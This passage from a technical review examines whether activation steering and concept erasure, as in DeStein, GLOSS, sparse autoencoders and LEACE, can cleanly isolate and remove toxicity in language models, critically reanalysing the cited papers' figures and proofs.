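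Using the same writer for both halves of a pair should cancel much of that writer's general style, for the same reason that rewriting twice does. But the two prompts differ in more than toxicity. The non-toxic prompt asks for a paraphrase that is "polite and completely non-toxic", so the halves of every pair here also differ in politeness. The toxic prompt presents the request as research on offensive language, which may produce textbook examples of abuse rather than what people actually post.

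Wang and colleagues filtered the outputs lightly, removing blank, irrelevant and nonsensical ones. All the non-toxic paraphrases and 99.6% of the toxic ones from Implicit Hate passed, but only 88.4% of the toxic ones from ToxiGen did. They think ToxiGen's toxic content is more explicit, so Vicuna's safety training blocked more of it. If so, the collection is missing some of the most aggressive examples. They acknowledge that the pairs may not capture the variety of human rewrites and that Vicuna's biases could carry over into steering vectors.

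Refusals also affect the polite half of each pair. According to *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation*, safety-trained models often fail to produce the detoxified text when asked to clean up a toxic sentence. The researchers avoided this problem by editing the activations of open models while the models rewrote ParaDetox sentences. They therefore used one activation method to create data that another could use.

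Weak rewriters may also remove toxicity by discarding the content. Dementieva and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, to rewrite Russian sentences politely. A classifier rated 90% of its outputs non-toxic, compared with 86% of human rewrites, so a researcher who checked only toxicity would have preferred LLaMA's. But the similarity in meaning between its outputs and the originals was 0.29, compared with 0.72 for the human rewrites, and some outputs weren't in Russian. Current models write far better.

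### Does it matter whether the pairs are parallel?

Li and colleagues tested the value of their pairs on GPT2-large with 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts. One variant kept the self-generated texts but used non-parallel pairs, and another used parallel pairs from ParaDetox.

| Source of the pairs | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated, parallel | 0.203 | 0.04 | 39.4 |
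| Self-generated, not parallel | 0.216 | 0.07 | 41.6 |
| ParaDetox, parallel | 0.327 | 0.19 | 32.1 |

The results were almost as good without parallel pairs. With 100 prompts, a toxicity probability of 0.07 instead of 0.04 means that three more prompts led to a toxic continuation, which could easily be chance. The small difference is less surprising because the subtraction ignores which texts are paired. The toxic and non-toxic texts that one model writes without a prompt also probably cover a similar range of topics, so matching them may correct little.

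Replacing the model's own text with ParaDetox weakened detoxification more, but the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. The ParaDetox vector also disturbed the model less, with a perplexity of 32.1. The original vector has the same perplexity at a strength of 0.3, where its toxicity is 0.270. At equal perplexity, the toxicity gap is therefore 0.057 rather than 0.124. More than half of the self-generated pairs' apparent advantage comes from their vector pushing the model harder at the same strength setting.

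The remaining gap has several possible causes. ParaDetox sentences come from social media rather than from the model, and they are 5 to 20 tokens long, while GPT2-large generated texts of up to 100 tokens. The crowd workers also made small edits, while GPT-4 rewrote everything in a respectful and positive manner. ParaDetox has some of the better pairs by the counterfactual definition, yet it produced the weaker detoxification. The extra positivity in GPT-4's rewrites may be part of why DeStein's vector works, since a model pushed towards cheerful text will also write fewer insults. Testing this would require keeping the toxic texts the same and changing only the rewriting instruction, which Li and colleagues did not do.

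If matching the model's own text matters more than parallelism, then imperfect pairs are a smaller obstacle to reducing toxicity than the limitations paragraph suggests. A researcher could sample a model's output, sort it by toxicity with a classifier, and subtract. Each model would then need its own texts, and a ready-made corpus would be second best. But the ablation measures toxicity, fluency and diversity, not whether the vector contains only toxicity, which was the reason for wanting parallel pairs.

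### How many pairs, and how clean?

DeStein's 20 pairs are few by the standards of later work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. They also measure only sampling noise, so a vector with a large politeness component can match the reference perfectly if the reference has the same component.

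Li and colleagues nevertheless saw no clear benefit from using more than 10 pairs. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.307 with 5 pairs, 0.209 with 10, 0.203 with 20, 0.229 with 40 and 0.213 with 60. Perplexity rose from 38.2 with 5 pairs to 51.9 with 10, then fell to 39.4 with 20, which suggests that which pairs are drawn matters at this scale.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) may explain why larger datasets showed no benefit. In its experiments, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose. A comparison at one fixed strength could therefore underrate the larger datasets. The study also found that collecting more examples helps more than choosing examples that differ as much as possible. DeStein instead uses a few pairs drawn from the most toxic 5% of the model's output.

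As for the quality of the pairs, Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted sets of 800 training pairs for behaviours such as power-seeking and survival instinct. They did not test toxicity, but the vectors come from the same subtraction. Replacing some pairs with random characters shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. Swapping the labels of some pairs also mainly shortened it, as one would expect, since reversing a fraction p of the pairs multiplies the average by 1 − 2p. A higher strength setting can compensate for the shortening in both cases.

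Pairs that consistently demonstrated a different behaviour did more damage. They shifted the vector towards that behaviour, and the steered model began to show it. Steering generally still worked with up to 10–20% of the pairs corrupted, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that. When the other behaviour was closely related to the intended one, the intended effect sometimes improved, but the model also showed the unwanted behaviour.

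Politeness in DeStein's pairs resembles this last case, except that it probably affects nearly all the pairs rather than a fifth. Anderson and colleagues found that a robust average, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data, protected well in most cases. It can't help when every pair shares the same shift, because no pair stands out. It was also least reliable for closely related behaviours.

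Agreement between pairs is another possible check, but it can't rule out a shared side-effect, which also makes pairs agree. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activation differences of the individual pairs point in similar directions, and this is easy to test before steering. In the example with toxicity, politeness and topic, however, the typical agreement between two pairs is about 4/5 without the politeness shift and about 5/6 with it, so the contaminated pairs would score slightly higher.

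*Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, the 2026 paper that introduces AUSteer, argues that parallel pairs are straightforward to build and that nearly all steering methods need them anyway. For a question with a known answer, the team pairs the question and its correct answer with the same question and a wrong answer. They choose the wrong answer at random for commonsense questions and by similarity in meaning for mathematics problems. For detoxification, they pair highly toxic entries from RealToxicityPrompts with safe responses. When they rebuilt all their pairs using the similarity method, the detoxification score on LLaMA2-7B-Chat changed little, from 89.24 to 89.99, and results on other tasks were also steady. Accuracy with 300 to 500 pairs was about as good as with 1,000.

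This is good evidence that pairs which change behaviour are easy to make. It doesn't conflict with what Li and colleagues wrote, because they were asking for two versions of one text, whereas a toxic prompt and a safe response may differ in topic, length and purpose as well as in toxicity. AUSteer is less exposed to such differences than DeStein because it uses the pairs to choose at most 100 individual numbers in the model and to set how strongly to scale them, and never adds the average difference itself. Even so, the AUSteer team calls the reliance on contrastive pairs "an inherent limitation" of existing steering methods and plans to look for ways to reduce or remove it.

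## Whether the mean difference is the toxicity direction

Suppose Li and colleagues had perfect pairs, whose two texts differ in toxicity and in nothing else. The shared side-effect s would vanish from the mean difference, and z would estimate t, the average change in a head's activation when toxicity goes away. To call z "the toxicity direction", one still needs four premises:

- The model encodes toxicity linearly, so that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers tracks it.
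- A single direction is enough to hold it.
- That direction is the same for every kind of toxicity and in every context.
- The available observations single the direction out, so that no other vector fits them equally well.

### Whether the encoding is linear

A mean difference exists however a model arranges its activations, so computing one doesn't show that the model represents toxicity linearly. For example, a number in some head could be −3 or +3 equally often on toxic texts, and 0 on their polite versions. The number would perfectly distinguish toxic texts from polite ones, but its mean difference would be zero, so adding z would leave it unchanged.

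Li and colleagues thought a toxicity direction was plausible because Park and colleagues had found directions for most of the concepts they tried. Their own evidence from probes suggests that some heads encode toxicity linearly and others don't. They also made a two-dimensional plot of the activations of one head whose probe was accurate, and took the visible gap between toxic and non-toxic texts as confirmation.

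Even the accuracy of the good heads may be misleading. Li and colleagues picked that head out of 720 for its accuracy. If the probes used only the 20 pairs that went into the vector, the validation set held eight texts, and about three of the 720 heads would get all eight right by guessing. The toxic texts in the pairs also carried a different cue from the non-toxic ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting the cue instead of toxicity.

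Larger data sets give mixed support. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on Jigsaw's comments was over 94% accurate on both GPT2-Medium and a small Qwen3 model. But only about one in ten of those comments is toxic, so unless the researchers balanced the two classes, a probe that always answered "non-toxic" would score about 90%. *Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one, a measure that doesn't depend on the balance. On Jigsaw's comments, single neurons averaged 54.7%, where guessing gives 50%, and classifiers that used a whole layer averaged 63.3%. So the information is spread over many neurons, as one would expect of a direction, but 63% is a modest score.

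The direction that best detects toxicity can also differ from the direction that produces it. If toxic and non-toxic activations are normally distributed around their means with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe is w = Σ⁻¹z, which points the same way as the mean difference z only in special cases, such as when the variance is equal in all directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object. If one rewrites every activation h as Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, a steering vector v must become Av to have the same effect, while a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same reading. A good probe is therefore not automatically a good steering vector, even though both are lists of d numbers.

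Shaik and colleagues similarly argue that earlier detoxification methods confuse the parts of a model that detect toxicity with the parts that generate it. DeStein does something like this when it uses a probe's accuracy to set how strongly it edits a head. That may be another reason the weighting made almost no difference, and why editing the heads with the worst probes still reduced toxicity a good deal.

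### One direction or several

*Projecting Out the Malice* presents the main evidence that one direction is not enough to capture toxicity. Its method, GLOSS, works on the feed-forward blocks. A block's output is the sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where each vᵢ is a vector stored by one of the block's units and each coefficient mᵢ depends on the input text. Earlier researchers identified "toxic vectors" among the vᵢ by their similarity to a probe's direction.

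When the GLOSS team set the coefficients of the 500 most toxic vectors to zero, average toxicity fell by only 0.08 on GPT2-Medium and 0.04 on Qwen3-0.6B. They conclude that the model rebuilds toxic content out of non-toxic vectors. This could happen because, as they also show, a vector that promotes harmless tokens when its coefficient is positive can promote swear words when the coefficient is negative.

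This result counts against the idea that toxicity depends only on a few hundred units, but not against a single toxicity direction. GPT2-Medium has 24 layers of 4,096 units, so the experiment switched off about half a percent of them. If the vectors of the other 98,000 units each had a small component along one toxicity direction, their sum could have a large one. The attention heads, which the experiment didn't change, could also contribute.

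The case for several directions rests on the method itself, which has three steps:

1. For each layer, the researchers run 500 toxic and non-toxic pairs through the model, subtract the feed-forward outputs, centre the differences, and apply singular value decomposition, which extracts the directions along which the differences are largest.
2. They convert each direction into scores over the vocabulary and count how many of its top tokens appear on a list of bad words. They keep only directions that score well above average.
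3. They combine the surviving directions from all layers into one subspace with projection matrix P, and replace the output weights W of the chosen layers' feed-forward blocks with (I − P)W. After that, these blocks can't write anything into the subspace.

The centring in the first step is odd if taken literally. Subtracting the average difference would remove DeStein's vector before the search begins, leaving directions that describe how the pairs differ from one another. The team's equations include a separate component for common words, so the team may mean that it subtracts that component instead.

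The subspace had between 5 and 14 dimensions, in models with 2,560 to 5,120. The table shows average toxicity on the 1,199 provocative prompts and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Detoxify scored the toxicity on the first ten tokens. ProFS is an earlier method that removes a separate subspace in each layer.

| Method | Qwen3-8B toxicity | Qwen3-8B perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity |
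|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.452 | 10.60 | 0.427 | 9.71 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 12.47 | 0.296 | 11.59 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 11.38 | 0.245 | 11.16 |
| GLOSS without the bad-word ranking | 0.298 | 15.24 | 0.305 | 12.47 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.462 | 13.83 | 0.413 | 12.57 |

The random subspace is a good control. Removing it left toxicity almost unchanged and raised perplexity more than removing the GLOSS subspace did, so GLOSS has found directions that matter for toxic text in particular. On Qwen3-14B, keeping more dimensions in the GLOSS subspace lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity. Toxicity therefore likely takes up more than one dimension. The results also suggest that 5 to 14 dimensions in the feed-forward blocks don't hold all of it, since more than half of the original toxicity remained on both models in the table.

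*Projecting Out the Malice* also claims, on weaker evidence, that the layers share their toxic directions. In the middle layers, the strongest direction corresponds to swear words. In Qwen3's last layer, it corresponds to words like "Conference" and "Broadcasting". The researchers took a direction d from a middle layer, added 100 × d to the average activation at the first and last layers, and found that the top tokens changed to swear words. But the conversion to vocabulary scores is linear, so adding enough of any vector that scores highly on swear words will bring them to the top. The experiment would probably have had the same result whether or not those layers use the direction.

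The subspace may also contain more than toxicity. The second direction in Llama-3.1-8B has "Male", "female" and words for sexual violence among its top tokens, and in GPT-J it has "males" and "Females". In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt is a woman's report that a man "shoved his hand". The untreated models mostly continued with a description of a sexual assault, which the classifier scored as highly toxic. In five of the six models, GLOSS changed the story so that the man reached for her wallet, phone or purse. A report of an assault isn't hostile to anyone, so the subspace seems to include sexual assault as a topic, as well as hostility. This is to be expected, because the method uses a list of bad words to choose which directions count as toxic.

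The objection about dimension applies less to DeStein than it seems to, because DeStein uses a separate vector for each head. Its additions to the running total can therefore point in a different direction in each of GPT2-large's 36 layers. But within any one head, the edit moves every text's representation along the same line.

### One vector for every kind of toxicity

Under Park and colleagues' definition of a concept's direction, the differences within all the pairs must point the same way regardless of context, and only their length may vary. Averaging hides any failure of this condition, because vectors that point in different directions can still be averaged.

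Suppose a head represents profanity along one axis and contempt for a group along another, at right angles to it. A researcher has 20 perfect pairs, of which 15 differ in profanity and 5 in contempt, each by one unit. The mean difference is 0.75 units of profanity and 0.25 units of contempt, which puts it 18 degrees from the profanity axis. Added at full strength to a contemptuous text with no swearing, it corrects a quarter of the contempt but also shifts the representation 0.75 units along the profanity axis, where no correction was needed. With 5 profane pairs and 15 contemptuous ones, the two amounts would be swapped. In such a head, z depends on the mixture of pairs in the sample, and the pairs that are easiest to build mostly differ in profanity.

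GLOSS offers some evidence that real models resemble this example. Some neighbouring layers had almost identical toxic directions, but others had quite different ones, and the researchers concluded that several distinct toxic directions exist. Some newer methods compute a different vector for each input.

Treating toxicity as one end of a contrast may also be a problem. A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.), points out that many concepts, such as whether a text is about an animal, have no natural opposite in the way that "male" or "past tense" does. It represents each such concept by its own vector, and a set of alternative categories by a polytope, a shape with many corners, instead of a single line between two ends. "Non-toxic" resembles "not about an animal" because it covers everything from recipes to love letters.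 Parallel pairs avoid this difficulty by giving each toxic text one particular counterpart, but the direction then depends on which counterpart the rewriter chose.

### What the angle between two directions means

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues attributed side effects to features that are almost, but not exactly, orthogonal. That explanation assumes that angles in activation space are meaningful, and Park and colleagues show why they may not be.

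At the last layer of a language model, the probability of a word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector that the model stores for the word. If we replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix, the products don't change, so every probability stays the same. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for both versions. But the angles between directions can change a lot. For example, if toxicity lies along (1, 0) and formality along (0, 1), they are at right angles. A matrix that leaves (1, 0) alone and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) puts them at 45 degrees.

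To choose among these versions, Park and colleagues start from meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To estimate one, Park and colleagues assume that a random word's value on one concept carries no information about its value on another, and they arrive at

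⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. The requirement doesn't fix the answer completely. It leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product, if one exists, converts a concept's direction among the word vectors into a steering vector that changes the probability of that concept and leaves all causally separable concepts unchanged. This would be very close to what Li and colleagues want. Park and colleagues build their steering vectors from word pairs this way because suitable pairs of whole texts are hard to find. For toxicity, however, the guarantee covers only concepts that can vary independently of it, and no choice of geometry will separate it from concepts that cannot. A remark can be courteous and hateful, but it is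 much less clear that one can be disrespectful and entirely non-toxic.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the Park group's two papers, reports that the orthogonality the group found appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a right angle between toxicity and some other concept is weak evidence that the two are independent.

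This problem does little harm to the mean difference itself. If we multiply a head's 64 numbers by any invertible matrix A and replace its slice of the output matrix, Wᵢ, with WᵢA⁻¹, the model computes the same function. The vector z becomes Az, but its contribution to the running total is still Wᵢz. DeStein's edit therefore has the same effect whichever of these equivalent sets of weights training produced. Yao and colleagues note that subtraction needs no inner product, while methods that rank directions by variance do. Cosine similarities between two heads' raw vectors, however, would mean very little.

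Linearity also seems less arbitrary than any particular vector. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, reports an "all-or-none" theorem, which states that under specific conditions a linear property holds in either all or none of the models that produce the same output probabilities.

### Whether the model's outputs can single out one vector

Even within one fixed set of weights, several vectors might steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is the normal case. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that links small changes in a layer's activation to changes in the scores for the next token. Adding αv to the activation changes the scores by approximately αJv. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

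J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same is true of v + 2v₀, v + 3v₀ and so on. Whenever such a v₀ exists, infinitely many vectors fit the observed behaviour, and nobody can tell from the outputs which of them the model "really" uses.

The algebra is correct but limited in three ways. First, it is a local linear approximation, but steering is useful only when the push is large enough to change what the model writes. Second, J depends on the text, so the same v₀ would have to be invisible for every prompt. Third, J covers only the next token, while an activation also affects later tokens through the attention heads.

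The amount of invisible space also matters. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that it makes up 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% in Qwen2.5-3B. They based this on activations from 200 prompts rather than on J, counting the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. They found about 60 of 4,096 for Llama and up to 139 of 2,048 for Qwen. By their own formula, those counts give over 98% and 93%, so the published percentages are wrong. More importantly, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked empty whatever the model was like. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the space they measured matches the one in the proof.

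They then tested the idea on both models, steering at the middle layer for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a mean difference v from 50 pairs of prompts. A classifier scored the steered text. In the main test, they added a random vector of length 1, at right angles to v, and compared the results on 100 new prompts. The average effect was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and researchers conventionally call effects below 0.2 negligible.

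This test is weak because the added vector has length 1 and may be much shorter than v, which the formula doesn't rescale to length 1. If v has length 10, for example, adding a unit vector turns it by less than 6 degrees, which is too little to expect a visible effect.

An appendix reports a fairer comparison, in which the added orthogonal vector is as long as v. It moved the next-token scores between 54% and 105% as far as v did, which is a substantial effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead stress that this shift was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the scores under v and under a random vector of equal length. But a ratio of about 0.71 would be expected even if the model responded equally to every direction, because two unrelated vectors of equal length lie √2 times that length apart, and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. For Llama and formality, v moved the scores by 119 and the orthogonal vector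 moved them by 64. Pythagoras' theorem then gives a distance of 135 between the scores under v and under a random vector, close to the measured 137. These numbers suggest that v has an unusually strong effect for its length, which is some evidence that the mean difference is a special direction.

The paper compares the mean difference with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation among the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the classifier scores of texts steered with the two vectors never differed by more than 0.26 standard deviations. The lowest cosine was for sentiment on Llama, where the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions but the scores differed by only 0.19. The vectors may be equivalent, with everything that matters to sentiment lying in the part they share. Or the scores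 may be similar because neither vector changed the sentiment much at that strength. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how far each vector moved the trait from its unsteered level, but the paper only reports effect sizes between steered texts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath did find larger differences when they tested several kinds of prompt, with the added vector's effect size reaching about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these differences to noisy classifiers. But an effect size is a difference divided by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should usually make it smaller.

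The traits did not include toxicity, though they did include politeness, which is closely related. The prompts in each pair were also poorly matched. For formality, one prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the other for a text to a friend about how the quarter went, so the vectors may contain much besides the trait.

Despite these objections, a drop in toxicity after steering doesn't prove that the vector is the model's own representation of toxicity. DeStein's ablations support this for toxicity specifically, since quite different sets of pairs and of heads all produced less toxic text. This matters little to someone who only wants cleaner output, because any component of the vector that has no effect on the output is harmless. An unwanted push towards politeness would still be a problem for them, because it does change the output.

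### Directions from sparse autoencoders

All the vectors so far depend on someone's examples of a contrast. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network, trained separately, that converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Each number in f is a feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that the corresponding feature adds to the activation. Because only a few features are active at a time, many respond to something people can recognise, such as swearing.

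Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They ran a string of profane and derogatory words through each one, noted which features responded most, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight features per layer. Selecting features this way therefore reintroduced labels, with the same emphasis on explicit words as GLOSS's list.

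Setting a toxic feature to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 on GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma, less than the best retrained baselines did. If that feature alone represented toxicity, removing it should have had a far larger effect. Subtracting the feature's direction from every token's representation reduced toxicity much more. With one feature in GPT-2's layer 5, strengths of 2 and above brought toxicity close to zero, and Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5. In the published abstract, Goyal and colleagues report an advantage of up to 20% over competing methods.

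The GPT-2 result is much less impressive because much of the steered text is incoherent, and nonsense also gets low toxicity scores. GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations and found nearly all of them incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. A strength of 1 already subtracts the feature's highest value in the autoencoder's training data, even at tokens where the feature is inactive. When Goyal and colleagues steered only texts or tokens that activated a toxic feature, GPT-2 stayed more fluent but its toxicity fell less. Gemma mostly remained fluent at all strengths, so its results are better evidence that the method works. Goyal and colleagues suggest that Gemma's larger size or a different type of autoencoder may explain this.

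Sparse autoencoders don't establish which direction is right either, because their features depend on how many the researcher allows. In a larger autoencoder, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's autoencoder of about 16,000 features with one of 65,000, steering with the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than before. Adding up the directions of all the toxic features in the layer reduced that gap to 0.01. A single toxicity direction in the smaller autoencoder is thus a sum of several in the larger one, and nothing in the model's activations shows which version is correct.

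## What complete separation would require

Complete separation would remove every trace of toxicity from a model's activations and change nothing else. Knowing the toxicity direction exactly would not be enough to achieve this, because the result also depends on how a researcher uses the direction. DeStein adds it to the activations. Other methods delete the part of each activation that lies along it, and a few come with a proof that a given class of probe can no longer recover the attribute. Complete separation would be stricter than any of these methods.

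### Moving, deleting and erasing

In a simple example, four texts each have an activation made of two numbers. The first number tracks toxicity and the second tracks the topic, with football at 1 and cooking at 3. The mean non-toxic activation minus the mean toxic activation is z = (−2, 0).

| Text | Original activation | After adding z | After deleting the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult about football | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
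| Insult about cooking | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Polite text about football | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Polite text about cooking | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) |

Adding z moves the insults to where the polite texts used to be. A probe trained to flag any text whose first number exceeds 1 now flags none of the four. The weights of the model's later layers were also set when insults were at 2, so those layers now respond to an insult much as they used to respond to a polite text, which is why steering changes behaviour. But the polite texts have moved by the same amount, so a new probe with its threshold at −1 separates the two groups as well as before.

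The same holds for any vector and any number of dimensions. A linear probe's score for an edited activation is w·(h + αz) = w·h + αw·z, so every text's score changes by the same constant and the texts' ranking stays the same. Subtracting αz restores the original activations exactly, so a nonlinear probe refitted to the edited activations can also be as accurate as before.

This applies only at the point of the edit. DeStein also edits every earlier layer, and nonlinear functions alter those changes by different amounts for different texts before they reach a later head. The representations of toxic and polite texts may end up closer together or further apart at that head, and finding out which would require a new probe on the edited model.

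Adding z only to the activations of the toxic texts would instead merge the four points in this example into two. But something, such as a separate classifier, would first have to identify the toxic texts, and it would then hold the information that the edited activations had lost.

Deletion, or projection, subtracts each activation's component along a chosen direction u of length 1: h → h − (h·u)u. In the table, each insult now coincides with the polite text on the same topic, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart, and the information about topic remains. This works well because the texts differ in toxicity along a single, known direction. Deleting a direction that is slightly off leaves some of the difference, and GLOSS, which deletes 5 to 14 dimensions, comes with no proof that these include every dimension that carries toxicity.

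### The LEACE theorem

Concept erasure is an edit to activations that can provably stop linear probes from detecting a concept. The standard result, from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023), covers every probe of the form w·h + b, where h is the activation, and every convex loss, including the usual loss for training classifiers. No such probe beats the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

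The first half of the proof assumes that toxic and polite texts have the same mean activation. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. The probe gives the same output at both means, so it can do no better than a constant guess. For the other half, Belrose and colleagues assume that a constant guess is optimal. The derivative of the loss with respect to the probe's weights must then be zero, and they show that this implies that the means are equal.

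An edit of the form h → Ph + b, where P is a matrix, changes the mean difference z to Pz. By the theorem, the edit erases toxicity for linear probes exactly when Pz = 0. Steering only adds a vector, so P is the identity matrix and Pz = z. DeStein therefore computes the mean difference, which an eraser must reduce to zero, but leaves it unchanged in the head where it adds the vector.

Many matrices satisfy Pz = 0. LEACE is the edit that satisfies it while changing the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a label with two values, the formula in the paper simplifies to

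h → h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·z)] z, with w = Σ⁻¹z

where μ is the average activation over all texts and Σ is their covariance matrix. Like steering, this moves every activation along z. The difference is that steering moves them all equally, while LEACE moves each one according to its score under w, which is the direction of the best linear probe. A text that scores as toxic moves one way, a text that scores as polite moves the other way, and the two averages meet at μ.

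Erasing a concept can considerably damage a model, even with the smallest possible edit. Using LEACE to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B raised the model's error at predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Toxicity matters less than grammar for predicting text, so erasing it should raise the error less, but the LEACE paper doesn't test this.

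The guarantee is also narrower than "perfect linear concept erasure", the phrase in the paper's title, might suggest:

- It concerns convex losses and not accuracy. Suppose three toxic texts score −1, −1 and 2 and three polite texts all score 0. Both averages are 0, but flagging every score below −0.5 gets five of the six right.
- It doesn't cover nonlinear probes. If the toxic texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the polite ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the means already coincide and LEACE changes nothing. Multiplying the two numbers still reveals the label, and a feed-forward block could compute something similar.
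- It holds at one point in the network. Later layers can recover the attribute from heads or token positions that nobody edited. An eraser fitted to an unedited model may also fail once earlier edits change its input, so Belrose and colleagues fit their erasers in order, each on the output of the edited layers before it.
- It holds exactly only for the texts used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that the squared error left on new data grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. DeStein's 20 pairs provide 40 texts for heads of 64 numbers, far too few for a dependable eraser.

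Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store an attribute in something like encrypted form.

### Why correlated attributes suffer

Erasing toxicity would cost little if everything else varied independently of it, but many useful attributes don't. A customer-service assistant, for example, should notice when a customer is angry, and angry messages are more often toxic. Suppose the mean difference for toxicity points along (1, 0) and the one for anger, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine c between them is 0.6. Orthogonal projection deletes the first number and leaves (0, 0.8), so 80% of the anger signal survives. In general the surviving share is

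√(1 − c²)

which is 0.995 at c = 0.1, 0.8 at c = 0.6, 0.44 at c = 0.9 and nothing at c = 1. In the first version of their paper, the DeStein team explained incomplete separation by features that are almost orthogonal. By this formula, deleting toxicity would cost a feature with a cosine of 0.1 only half a percent of its signal. Serious losses require a much larger overlap.

Steering has a different side effect. For every unit it moves a text away from toxicity, it also moves the text 0.6 units towards calm, although the difference between angry and calm texts stays the same size. The model may then respond to a furious customer as if they were mildly annoyed.

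The shrinkage by a factor of √(1 − c²) is specific to orthogonal projection. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) uses an oblique projection, which removes one direction and leaves another unchanged. In the example, the map (x, y) → (0.75y, y) sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. Such a map exists unless the two directions coincide.

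The oblique projection doesn't recover any lost information, because the first number in its output is a copy of the second. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either projection. An oblique projection can still help a language model, because the model's later layers keep their old weights, which rely on anger being represented in its usual place.

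He and colleagues prove that correlation between toxicity and another trait creates a conflict that no projection can avoid. Suppose 80% of toxic texts are angry and 20% of polite ones are. A score of 1 for angry texts and 0 for calm ones averages 0.8 on toxic texts and 0.2 on polite ones. But after linear erasure, every linear score must have the same average on both groups. To still separate angry from calm texts by one point within each group, the score must be 0.6 lower on toxic texts than on polite texts of the same tone. An angry toxic text then scores 0.4 and an angry polite one scores 1, so anyone who looks only at angry texts can detect toxicity again.

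They proved that, for any two associated binary labels, a linear eraser must either lose the linear signal for the useful label or leave the unwanted label detectable within at least one of the useful label's groups. They tested this on images rather than text, using 85 pairs of facial attributes, and found such leakage after LEACE in all four image models.

They also propose a variant of LEACE that erases the unwanted label within each group. This looks like the better target for detoxification, since it would hide which of several equally angry texts are toxic without hiding anger. Toxic texts would still be partly detectable, because anger predicts toxicity.

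The conflict also applies to nonlinear probes. If edited activations contain no information about toxicity, then nothing computed from them does either. Knowing whether a text is angry gives some information about whether it is toxic, so no probe can determine anger exactly from those activations. Therefore no editing method, however good the pairs, can remove all information about toxicity and also fully preserve an attribute correlated with it.

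### How much could survive a perfect erasure?

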